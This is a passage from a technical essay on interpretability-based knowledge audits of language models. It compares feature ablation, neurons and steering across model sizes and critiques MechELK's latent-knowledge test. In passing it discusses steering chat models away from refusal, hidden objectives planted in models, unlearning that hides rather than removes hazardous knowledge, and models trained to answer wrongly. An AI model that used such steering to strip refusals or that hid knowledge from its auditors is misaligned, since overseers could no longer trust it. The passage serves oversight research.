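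1.48% × (7.1/32)^0.3 ≈ 0.94% for Gemma 2 2B

1.48% × (4.6/32)^0.3 ≈ 0.83% for Gemma 2 9B

The reported shares are 0.47% and 0.14%, so on this estimate dictionary width explains only part of the decline. The estimate could well be too low, because it assumes the number of concepts in a layer grows in proportion to the length of the vector, which nobody has measured. A direct test would apply the first detector to much wider dictionaries for the 9B model. If the share rose towards that of the 2B model, the decline would have come from the dictionaries.

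### Same family, different model

Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends more on the dictionary family than on model size. According to their abstract, features from Google's and the BatchTopK dictionaries are needed, while those from LlamaScope are redundant on the same base model. But they didn't compare LlamaScope with the other two families on the same base model; they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the others only on Gemma.

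| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant effect | Median change (logits) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
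| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The last column is the basis for calling LlamaScope's features redundant. Cho and colleagues passed the residual vector through the model's output layer immediately after the edit and ranked every token in the vocabulary. A feature "recovers" if its word's average rank is no worse than about twice what it was before the ablation, so a word that slips from 400th to 800th place still counts. Because the ranking uses the vector from the edited layer, before any later layer can respond, high recovery means that the rest of the vector already favoured the word about as strongly, not that the model repaired the damage.

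By the other measure, Llama's features have the largest effect. Ablating one typically lowers the word's final logit by 0.37, more than a hundred times the figure for Gemma 2 2B with Google's dictionaries. An auditor could therefore call the same features redundant or highly influential, depending on the measure. DeepSeek-R1-8B has the same number of layers as Llama, vectors of the same length and dictionaries from the same family, yet its median change is 120 times smaller. Neither model size nor dictionary family explains this difference.

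The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in late layers lower the word's logit much more than ablations in early layers, but the early ones disrupt the layers that follow more. In Llama, the largest drop, 1.83 logits on average, occurs in layer 1. A difference between two models compared at one layer each could therefore come from layer depth rather than model size.

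### Same model, different dictionary

The two smaller Gemmas make a better test because each has dictionaries from two families. With Google's dictionaries, single-word features have a significant effect in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B but in only 9 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B, even though the number of features tested per layer was similar. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the smaller model relies less on such features.

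With the BatchTopK dictionaries, the effects are significant in 18 of the 1B model's 25 layers, and the average drop in the last quarter of layers is 0.229 logits in the 1B model and 0.182 in the 2B model. With Google's dictionaries, the drops are 0.043 in the 1B model and 0.262 in the 2B model, so the choice of dictionary reverses which model appears to depend more on these features.

Recovery also depends on the dictionary. With Google's dictionaries, it falls from 90.8% at 1B parameters to 70.6% at 2B and 62.1% at 9B, which on its own would suggest that larger models have fewer substitutes for a word feature. With the BatchTopK dictionaries, it barely changes between 1B (68.4%) and 2B (68.0%).

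Even the comparison within Google's Gemma family isn't controlled. The 1B model belongs to a later generation, with different training data and architecture. Its dictionaries must come from the later Gemma Scope 2 release, since the first release was for Gemma 2, so they were probably trained with a different recipe too.

Cho and colleagues also found 627 cases in which both dictionary families had a feature for the same word at the same layer of the same model. Ablating the BatchTopK feature worsened the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Google's. For "al", as in "et al.", at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablation lowered the word's logit by 2.72 with one dictionary and 0.38 with the other. Results were far more consistent for words from code and mathematics. In 93% of those pairs, ablating either dictionary's feature disrupted nearly the same number of later layers,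 compared with 29% for function words such as "the".

Recovery for the matched words was similar with the two dictionaries, at 67.5% and 65.6%. The large gap in Gemma 3 1B may therefore come partly from differences in the words and layers that the dictionaries cover. However, three quarters of the matched pairs are from the 2B model, where recovery was already similar before matching.

One possible cause of these differences is the rule that decides which features are active. Google's dictionaries use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. A TopK dictionary activates a fixed number of features on each token, while BatchTopK fixes the average number. When Cho and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU features had a larger effect (311 places versus 200). This is the opposite of the result for the matched words,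 so the activation rule alone can't explain that result.

Other details of the training recipe also matter. Google's dictionary for that layer and one from the volunteers both use the JumpReLU activation rule and have similar widths. Ablating a single-word feature typically made the word's rank 1.4 times worse with Google's dictionary and 4.2 times worse with the volunteers'. The model and layer were the same, so the difference must come from the dictionaries.

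### One word, several features

Split features can also make ablation results differ between two dictionaries for the same model. If one dictionary has a single feature for "Manhattan" and the other has three with nearly the same direction, an auditor who ablates one feature at a time would call the single feature necessary and each of the three redundant.

Zhang and Wang found this kind of redundancy in many of the hundreds of dictionaries they examined. It was worst among the features that contribute most to the total activation, which were also harder to interpret than the rest. The ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. Averaging a quality score over all features hides these problems, because thousands of rarely active features outweigh the few that an auditor is most likely to encounter.

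Cho and colleagues found a result that fits the splitting account well. They compared TopK dictionaries for the same layer that allowed 25, 50, 75 or 100 features to be active at once. As that number rose, the average effect of ablating a single-word feature fell from 0.152 logits to 0.094, 0.060 and 0.036, so the effect at 100 active features was about a quarter of the effect at 25. Cho and colleagues didn't ablate the features in groups, which would show whether the total effect stayed constant. The average effect per feature didn't shrink in this way in JumpReLU dictionaries.

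### Seeds and training data

Two dictionaries trained with the same recipe can differ because training starts from random values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. It also cites later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little of the signal and fall within small subspaces that recur across seeds. If that is right, a result for a whole subspace could be reproduced after retraining even if a result for a single feature could not.

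The amount of training text has a similar influence. The same paper compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. It counted a feature as reproduced only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In a BatchTopK dictionary, 2% of features met this standard after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet when reconstructions replaced the original vectors, the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than the reference at preserving the model's predictions, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual features would reappear in another dictionary.

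A looser test, which requires two features to be each other's closest match but sets no minimum cosine, gives 67% to 83%. It also accepts some poor matches. In one pair from another type of dictionary, the feature in the small-data version responds to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responds to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three published example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that both started training from the same random values. Dictionaries that started from different values would probably agree even less.

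Training on more text did not reliably reduce fragmentation either. Fragmentation occurs when other features take over part of a concept that should belong to a single feature. An auditor therefore can't assume that a large training run will put "Manhattan" in one feature.

### Individual neurons as an alternative

An auditor might prefer to avoid the dictionary's problems by working with the model's neurons instead. These are hidden units in a transformer's layers, and each adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. (Chaudhary and Geiger's city experiments used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the residual vector, which are different.) Neurons are part of the model itself, so they have no separate width, seed or training recipe. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

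In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view is mistaken. He splits each neuron into two halves, one for strong positive activations and one for strong negative ones. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

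Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

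Neurons can also work about as well as features in causal tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by keeping about 200 neurons at their natural values and setting the rest to their averages. This reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and circuits of dictionary features had to be about the same size to do as well. The result depends on choosing the neurons well, since an older method of estimating their importance did worse.

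The main limitation for a knowledge audit is that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so an auditor may be able to use them to see how the model recalls it. But if ablating a single neuron changed nothing, that would be as uninformative as the same result with a dictionary feature. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, and to help show that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

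Using neurons instead of features doesn't solve the problem of comparing model sizes either. When Cammarata trained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, the small versions had a single neuron for cars and the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. He takes this as evidence that networks are orderly at every size, and he may be right. But an auditor who ablated the car neuron in a small model and one of the car neurons in a large model would see a smaller effect in the large one, just as with a split feature.

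The choice between shares and counts matters here too. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number kept rose about twentyfold. An auditor of the largest model therefore has about twenty times as many neurons to examine, even though the lower share suggests that larger models are easier to audit.

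## The same kind of intervention in smaller and larger models

An auditor can't tell from the number of features or neurons whether editing them has more or less effect in a larger model. Researchers have repeated several interventions at different model sizes, with mixed results. Steering chat models towards or away from refusal had less effect in larger models, while steering base models towards a chosen word had more. Both studies used dense directions. The few studies that used sparse features show no clear trend.

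### Two trends in opposite directions

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They measured how far a dense direction, added at one layer, could change how often a model chose to refuse a harmful request. With x for the number of parameters in billions and y for the effect at the most responsive layer, they fitted

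y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline falls between the two smaller models. A curve with three constants will fit almost any decline of this shape across three sizes, so the good fit is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also fails outside that range, since it gives a change of 1.66 at 1B and a rate can't change by more than 1. The results show only that steering had less effect in the larger models, for one behaviour in one model family.

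*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that the effect of steering grew with model size across five Pythia base models. The test used 23 concept families, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". For each family, Billa averaged the residual vectors of the prompts with each answer and took the difference between the two averages. Billa then added this dense direction to the residual vectors of prompts that called for one answer and measured how much the probability of the other answer rose.

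| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| "Steerable" families, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 32 |

The mean effect is about 3.4 times as large in the 6.9B model as in the 160M model, but the 410M model matches the 6.9B model. The 1B model has a smaller effect than both, and fewer layers than the 410M model. The effect follows the number of layers at least as well as the number of parameters. This may be partly an artefact, because Billa used the layer with the largest effect for each concept, which gives a deeper model more chances to produce a large effect.

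The number of steerable families rises more steadily and levels off at 2.8B. A family counts as steerable if, at some layer, applying the model's output layer directly to the residual vector ranks the right word first on more than 10% of prompts. This criterion doesn't measure the effect of steering. Billa lists the individual families for Gemma 2 2B. The even–odd family passes with 27%, although steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. Steering had the same effect, 0.024, on the hot–cold family, which passes, and the big–small family, which fails.

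The Llama and Pythia results can both be right. Pythia stops at 6.9B and Llama 2 starts at 7B, so a single curve that rises to about 7B and then falls would fit both. But the studies differ in so many other ways that we don't need to assume such a curve. Meta trained the Llama chat models to refuse, whereas the Pythia models had only learned to predict text. The refusal test offered two written options, while the Pythia test measured one word's probability among the whole vocabulary. Refusal steering worked best about 40% of the way through the network. Where Billa examined word steering layer by layer, it worked mainly in the last quarter.

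The ranking of concepts seems to carry over from smaller to larger models better than the size of the effect does. Billa's measure of how readable a concept is in Qwen 2.5 1.5B predicted how well steering would work in the 7B version, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Concepts that have almost no effect in any model inflate this correlation. Still, an auditor could use a small model to decide which edits to try in a large one, without expecting effects of the same size.

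### Sparse features at more than one size

*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* tests whether editing sparse features can switch the output language of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, editing the best feature switched the output to Chinese in 98% of cases, to Japanese in 94%, to Spanish in 89% and to French in 85%. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the best of three features at each layer. They present the 2B results only as curves across the layers and describe them as qualitatively similar. The edit therefore works at both sizes, but these results don't show whether it works better at one of them.

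In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries, 30 for each of three models. Each dictionary had about 16,000 features and was trained at a layer just before the middle of the model. They steered each model with one feature at a time and had a language model grade whether each reply showed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The three grades combine into a score from 0 to 2, which is zero if the reply fails on any of them.

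| How they chose the features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By effect on related output words | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in the model's confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The 3B model scores highest in every row. Within the Gemma family, the 9B model is slightly ahead in the first two rows and behind in the third, so the trend with size depends on how the features are picked. The third row also uses the most lenient selection method, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each dictionary. The fixed dictionary width is a confounder here, as in the single-word comparison.

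In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested feature ablation on Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. They found that reasoning collapsed in the 2B model, though the 9B model also lost some ability when the edits were large.

Here are these results next to the cross-size comparisons from earlier audits.

| Behaviour | What the researchers edited | Sizes | Change with size |
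|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 2 chat | Dense direction | 7B, 13B, 70B | Smaller effect |
| Choice of word, Pythia | Dense direction | 160M to 6.9B | Larger effect, unevenly |
| Choice of name, Pythia | Attention heads | 410M to 12B | More of the damage reaches the output |
| Output language, Gemma 2 | One sparse feature | 2B, 9B | Works at both, no comparable figures |
| Writing about a concept, Gemma 2 | One sparse feature | 2B, 9B | Depends on how one picks the feature |
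| Facts about countries, Gemma 2 | Groups of sparse features | 2B, 9B | About the same |
| Broken grammar rules, Gemma 3 | Groups of sparse features | 270M, 1B, 4B | Fails the full test at all three |

Only the row on countries concerns stored facts, and it has two sizes and ten countries.

### How the choice of units can create a trend

If a larger model has longer residual vectors, an edit of the same length disturbs it less, and the effect may shrink for that reason alone. For example, an edit of length 10 is 20% of a vector of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. An auditor could instead make the edit a fixed percentage of the vector's length, or scale it to the natural contrast, which is the average difference along the chosen direction between two kinds of ordinary prompt, such as questions about known and unknown films.

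Suppose the natural contrast is 5 in a small model with vectors of length 50, and 10 in a large model with vectors of length 200. Suppose also that in both models, abstention rises in proportion to the amount added, by 20 points for each natural contrast.

| Size of the edit | Small model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length 10 | 2 contrasts, +40 points | 1 contrast, +20 points | Effect halves |
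| 20% of the vector | length 10, 2 contrasts, +40 points | length 40, 4 contrasts, +80 points | Effect doubles |
| One natural contrast | length 5, +20 points | length 10, +20 points | No change |

The two models respond identically to the kind of difference that ordinary text produces, but an auditor who measured everything correctly could still report either that steering gets weaker with size or that it gets stronger.

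Raw length is the hardest to defend. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions for ten of Billa's concepts ranged in length from 2.4 to 149, so even within one model the same raw length would be very large for one concept and small for another.

An edit's length relative to the vector it changes is useful for comparing how much two edits disturb a model, but a few very large coordinates can distort this measure. If one coordinate of a vector is 190 and the rest together have length 62, the whole vector has length 200. An edit of length 10 to the other coordinates is 5% of the whole but 16% of the part it acts on. Luo and colleagues add that matching the total size of two edits does not make them comparable if one acts at a single layer and the other at every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, sparse features looked more efficient than a dense direction spread over all layers, but the result reversed when both acted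 at the same layer.

The natural contrast is the most meaningful unit for a knowledge audit, because it tests how the model responds to differences it actually encounters. Billa's edits and the language edits both use average natural differences. Ali and colleagues did something similar, but they gave each direction the average length of the differences between paired prompts, which can exceed the length of the average difference. If one pair differs by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), the average difference is (3, 0), with length 3, but the average length is 5, so the edit is two thirds too large. The size of this excess depends on how closely the differences agree in direction, which could change with model size.

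The effect on the output also needs a stated unit, because the same change in logits can produce different changes in probability. For example, an edit that shifts the balance between two answers by 2 logits can raise the target answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 or from 0.01 to 0.07. A chat model that already refuses nearly every harmful request therefore has little room to refuse more often. This may be why steering away from refusal had larger effects than steering towards it in all three Llama 2 models. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that chat training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal.

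Dividing the effect by the natural difference in behaviour, as Che and Li do, partly solves this, but the result becomes unreliable when a small model barely shows the behaviour. Suppose the natural difference is 2 points in the small model and 40 in the large one, and an edit reproduces half of it in each. On 200 questions, that half is two answers in the small model and 40 in the large one, so only the large model's share is reliable enough to report. An auditor should also give the unscaled effects.

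### When a trained direction does more than the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that copying part of the internal state from one prompt into another often changes the answer more than copying all of it, when that part lies along a direction trained to change the answer. One might have expected the natural contrast between the two prompts to limit the effect.

Copying part of the difference between two prompts can change the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the model's state has two coordinates, the output is their sum, and the two prompts' states differ by (1, 0). Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Copying only the part of the difference that lies along a direction tilted 22.5 degrees from the first axis towards the second changes the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The extra increase comes from changing the second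 coordinate, which affects the output but is the same in both prompts. Copying the remainder, (0.15, −0.35), lowers the output by 0.21, so the two parts together raise it by 1. The first axis best isolates the difference between the prompts, but the tilted direction has the largest effect on the output.

The standard training method searches for a direction that makes the other prompt's answer as probable as possible, so it favours directions like the tilted one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, the trained direction typically had 1.6 to 3.0 times the effect of copying the whole state, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, its effect was typically within 3% of that target, so the training objective accounts for most of the excess.

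Inside the network, trained directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state about as often in large models as in small ones. On three grammar tasks, this happened at 1,190 of 1,218 places in six models with up to 1 billion parameters and at 1,322 of 1,352 places in four models with 7 to 9 billion, which is 98% in both groups. In the small models, 56% to 65% of the trained directions' total effect went beyond what whole-state copying produced, even when the researchers also copied a second part of the sentence where that helped. In the large models, the share was 58% to 71%. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't test this difference because they mapped only three tasks in the large models.

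At the last state before the output, the trained direction's advantage grew with model size. Models were compared within a family, task by task, using the ratio of the effect of intervening on the trained direction to the effect of intervening on the whole state. The table shows the median change in that ratio for all tasks and for RAVEL's facts about cities, laureates and other subjects.

| Family | From | To | All tasks | RAVEL facts |
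|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M | 6.9B | +16% | +9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 7B | +18% | −1% |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 8B | +29% | −3% |

From Qwen 2.5 7B to 32B, the ratio grew by a further 9% across all tasks. For stored facts, which matter most to a knowledge audit, it hardly changed with model size in Qwen or Llama. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the RAVEL questions are filtered separately for each model, so the test questions differ between sizes. In addition, the two smaller Llama models were made by pruning and distilling the 8B model, so they are not independent examples of smaller models.

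The effect of a trained direction can grow by about 20% with model size without any change in how much the whole state contributes. That growth alone therefore doesn't show that larger models represent the knowledge more strongly. An auditor who trains a direction at each size should also report the effect of intervening on the whole state at the same place.

Directions computed as the difference between two averages are much less prone to this problem, since they aren't trained to have a large effect. In the six small models, with one task excluded, their summed effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole state. The steering directions used for Llama 2 and Pythia are of this type, but those studies added the directions to the vector instead of copying values, and Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test adding. The supervised directions in the city experiments are more prone to the problem, because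 researchers trained them on the results of edits. Those experiments counted right answers, and when both edits get every answer right, the count doesn't show that one of them overshoots.

### Choosing comparable layers

Layer 13 is halfway through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B but less than a third of the way through the 42 layers of the 9B model. Comparing the same layer number in both models would compare different stages of processing, so researchers usually compare layers at similar relative depths. Wang and colleagues used layers between 46% and 48% of the way through each model.

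Matching layers by relative depth is a sensible default, but it can miss the layers where an edit works. Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". At the middle layer, the edit changed nothing in Gemma 2 2B or in OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. It did redirect the answers at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo. Gemma, for example, placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris. An auditor who tested only the middle layers would have found no effect at either size and might have called that a consistent result.

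The range of layers where steering works can also be narrow. On geography questions, steering Gemma at layer 25 produced 0.1% of the effect of steering it at layer 22. If the best layer is at 85% of the depth in one model and 80% in another, steering both at 85% could make the second look almost impossible to steer.

Testing every layer avoids this but favours deeper models, as in the Pythia comparison. It is fairer to choose the layer on one set of questions, using the same rule for every model, and measure the effect on another set. Publishing the effect at every layer would show readers whether it has weakened or only moved to a different depth.

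### Choosing comparable questions

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, which can make an intervention seem to work differently in them even when it doesn't. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions concern famous facts and another 40 concern lesser-known ones. A small model correctly answers only the questions about famous facts, and a large model correctly answers both groups. In either model, ablating a certain set of features destroys half of the correct answers about famous facts and 90% of those about lesser-known facts. The small model therefore loses 50% of its correct answers and the large model loses 70%, although the ablation has the same effect on each group of facts in both models.

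The small model loses 20 of its 40 correct answers, or 50%. The large model loses 20 of the 40 famous facts and 36 of the 40 others, which is 56 of 80, or 70%. As a share of all 100 questions, the losses are 20 and 56 percentage points. On the 40 questions that both models can answer, each loses 50%. The overall losses differ because the large model's total includes 40 facts that the small model doesn't know. Comparing the models in Ferrando and colleagues' study raises the same problem, because the labels depend on what each model knows.

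It may also explain part of the growth in Pythia. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that the right word was readable from the best layer on 47% to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on the subject, but on at most 17% of those it got wrong. More families would then count as steerable in a larger model because it answers more of the prompts correctly. Results for only the prompts that every Pythia size gets right would test this, but Billa doesn't report them.

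Using only the shared questions also creates a problem, because questions the smallest model can answer are easy for the largest, which probably answers them with more confidence. If the right answer leads by 2 logits in the small model and by 5 in the large one, an ablation that reduces this lead by 3 logits makes the small model fail but leaves the large model's answer unchanged. The auditor should report the change in the lead as well as the number of lost answers, and should test lesser-known facts separately in the models that know them.

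### Choosing comparable features

The simplest way to match features between models is to apply the same selection rule to each. The language-switching study did this with the 2B and 9B models, selecting in each the features whose activations differed most between English sentences and their translations. This makes the features comparable in what activates them, but it doesn't solve the problem of split features.

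Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a shared dictionary instead. They run four models on the same text and train one encoder to read all four internal states, h₁ to h₄, and produce a single list of 65,536 feature activations, z. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its state from that list. To add a fifth model, they leave the encoder and the features as they are and fit only a linear decoder D:

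z = Enc(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥ₅ = Dz

Feature 500 then means the same thing for every model, and the decoder shows how strongly the new model's state varies with it. A second dictionary covers what the shared features don't reconstruct in the new model.

The atlas fits models noticeably worse when they are added after it is trained. Its reconstruction left between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, but 59% in Mistral 7B and 73% in Qwen 2.5 7B, which Wu and Che added later. Replacing the original state with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 1.04 in Qwen and by at most 0.15 in the models used for training. The second dictionary is therefore essential for the added models. When the researchers planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, the second dictionary ranked the planted mechanism first in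 all six runs.

All five models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the atlas has not been tested for comparing models of different sizes. Such a comparison would face an extra difficulty, because the encoder takes no input from the new model. Suppose four large models recognise an obscure film, and a "known film" feature is active in the atlas. The atlas assigns the same activation to a 270M model that has never learned about the film. That activation shows what the large models recognise, and the small model's decoder shows only how its state tends to vary with the activation. To find out whether the small model recognises the film, an auditor would still have to look for the signal in that model's own state and intervene on it there.

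### An experiment that would isolate size

No published study seems to have repeated the same intervention on features for stored facts across several model sizes while holding the training data, architecture and dictionary recipe fixed. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need a family of models trained on the same text for the same number of tokens, with width and depth growing by a fixed rule. They would train several dictionaries for each model, using the same recipe and the same number of features per coordinate of the residual vector, then select features by the same rule. In the main test, they would swap the features' natural values between matched prompts, using questions that every model answers correctly. They would compare the effect with that of swapping random features of equal activity, as a control, and with that of copying the whole state, as a reference.

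Comparing sizes also requires more than one model per size. Testing each model on thousands of questions makes its estimate precise, but doesn't show how much two models of the same size differ. With one model at each of three sizes, random differences alone would put the effects in steadily falling order one time in six, compared with one in 120 for five sizes. The decline across the three Llama 2 models is therefore weaker evidence about size in general than one might expect from the number of test questions.

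The Gemma 3 dictionaries allow part of this experiment. The models at all five sizes share a tokenizer, so the same prompt splits into the same tokens. But the models differ in more than size. Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 27B model on 14 trillion, and the 270M model on 6 trillion, which is more than it used for the 1B or 4B model. Only the three larger models accept images.

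The fixed dictionary widths are easier to work around. The narrower dictionaries have about 26 features per coordinate in the 270M model and 3 in the 27B model. The wider dictionary for the 27B model has 49, so the auditor can at least test the 27B model at ratios below and above the small model's. Pythia offers better control over the training text, but researchers would probably have to train most of the dictionaries themselves.

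Even on Gemma 3, an auditor could learn a good deal from three edits at each model size, all made at the same token: exchanging the values of the selected features, the value along a dense direction, and the whole state. If only the feature edit lost its effect as the models grew, the dictionaries would be the likely cause. If the dense direction edit lost its effect too, but exchanging the whole state still changed the answer, the state at that token would still contain the information, in directions that neither method had found. If exchanging the whole state also had less effect, the larger models would probably be getting the answer from other tokens as well.

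## Proposed rules for certifying knowledge

An auditor who has measured the effect of an edit, at one or more model sizes, still needs a rule for deciding from that effect what the model knows. The most direct proposed rule, which certifies that a model knows an answer if pushing along some feature makes the answer more probable, fails because a model that is only guessing can pass. Statistical methods are useful for establishing that an effect is real, but they don't establish what it means. A more promising approach is to test a rule on models that researchers have deliberately given a piece of knowledge and on models from which they have withheld it, and count the rule's mistakes.

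### MechELK's score and threshold

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose a method for finding latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model has but doesn't express in its answer. To define it, they append each candidate answer to the question in turn and take the residual vector r at the last token. The model has latent knowledge of the right answer if it outputs something else, and if at some layer there is a direction w such that

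w · r(right answer) > w · r(wrong answer), for every wrong answer

The method starts by choosing a layer and 20 features. The layer is the one where copying in the state from the prompt with the right answer does most to raise that answer's probability. The features are those whose activations differ most between the right answer and the wrong ones. It then pushes the residual vector for the plain question a small distance ε each way along a feature's direction d and computes

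score = [P(right answer | r + εd) − P(right answer | r − εd)] / 2ε

A feature's score is the change in the answer's probability per unit of push. Park and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and pass a feature if its score is above 0.15. Their central proposition is that the model has latent knowledge of the answer if at least one feature passes. In the last step, they add a weighted sum of the passing directions to the residual vector and read the model's new answer.

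### Why a passing feature doesn't show knowledge

The definition is too easy to satisfy. Three candidate answers give three vectors, which form a triangle, and a triangle can be rotated to put any corner at the top. Similarly, with four answers and a residual vector of 4,096 coordinates, there is almost always a direction that ranks the right answer first, and another that ranks any given wrong answer first. The only exception is an answer whose vector is a weighted average of the others. By this definition, a model has latent knowledge of the right answer to nearly every question it gets wrong. The definition would be much more meaningful if it required one direction to work for many questions, including some that the auditor hadn't used to find it.

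The proposition doesn't follow from the definition either. The first step of its proof is that a small push along the passing directions raises the right answer's probability, and the second is that a large enough push therefore makes it the top answer. The second step can fail, because a feature for "Scandinavia" could raise the probability of the right answer, "Sweden", while raising "Norway" more. Even if the push did make the right answer the top one, that result would be about an edited vector, and the definition compares unedited vectors. Suppose the passing direction is (1, 0), the vector after the right answer is (0, 1) and the vector after a wrong answer is (2, 0). The direction then gives the right answer 0 and the wrong answer 2, so it ranks the wrong answer higher. Some other direction will satisfy the definition, but only because there is nearly always a direction that does.

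The more serious problem is that pushing towards any answer tends to make that answer more probable. Suppose a model has no information about where Astrid Lindgren was born and gives each of four countries a probability of 0.25. Its dictionary has a feature for each country, and pushing one unit along a feature raises the logit of that country's name by one. The score for each country is then about 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.19, which is above the threshold.

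| Model and target answer | Probability before the push | Logits added per unit | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, target "Sweden" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.19 | passes |
| Guessing, target "Norway" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.19 | passes |
| Has the fact but suppresses it, target "Sweden" | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | fails |

The last row shows the opposite error. Park and colleagues define their score with the logarithm of the probability, but they compute it from the probability itself, which can't change much when it starts near zero. The threshold is therefore hardest to reach when a model holds a fact and strongly suppresses it, which is the case the method is meant to catch.

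An obvious control is to run the whole procedure with a wrong answer as the target. If "Norway" passed about as often as "Sweden", the score would measure how easily interventions can change the model's answer. Park and colleagues' main experiments compare their method with other methods but don't include this control.

The slope is sensible to compute, since Guo and colleagues found that gradients of this kind predict the effect of a small edit. But it is a mistake to treat the slope as evidence of what the model knew before the edit.

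### What the MechELK experiments measured

Park and colleagues tested MechELK on Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B. They used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 1,200 factual questions for models trained to answer wrongly (Quirky LM), and 400 scenarios about deception. The table compares how often MechELK and CCS produced the right answer. CCS is an earlier method that looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

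| Questions | Model | MechELK | CCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
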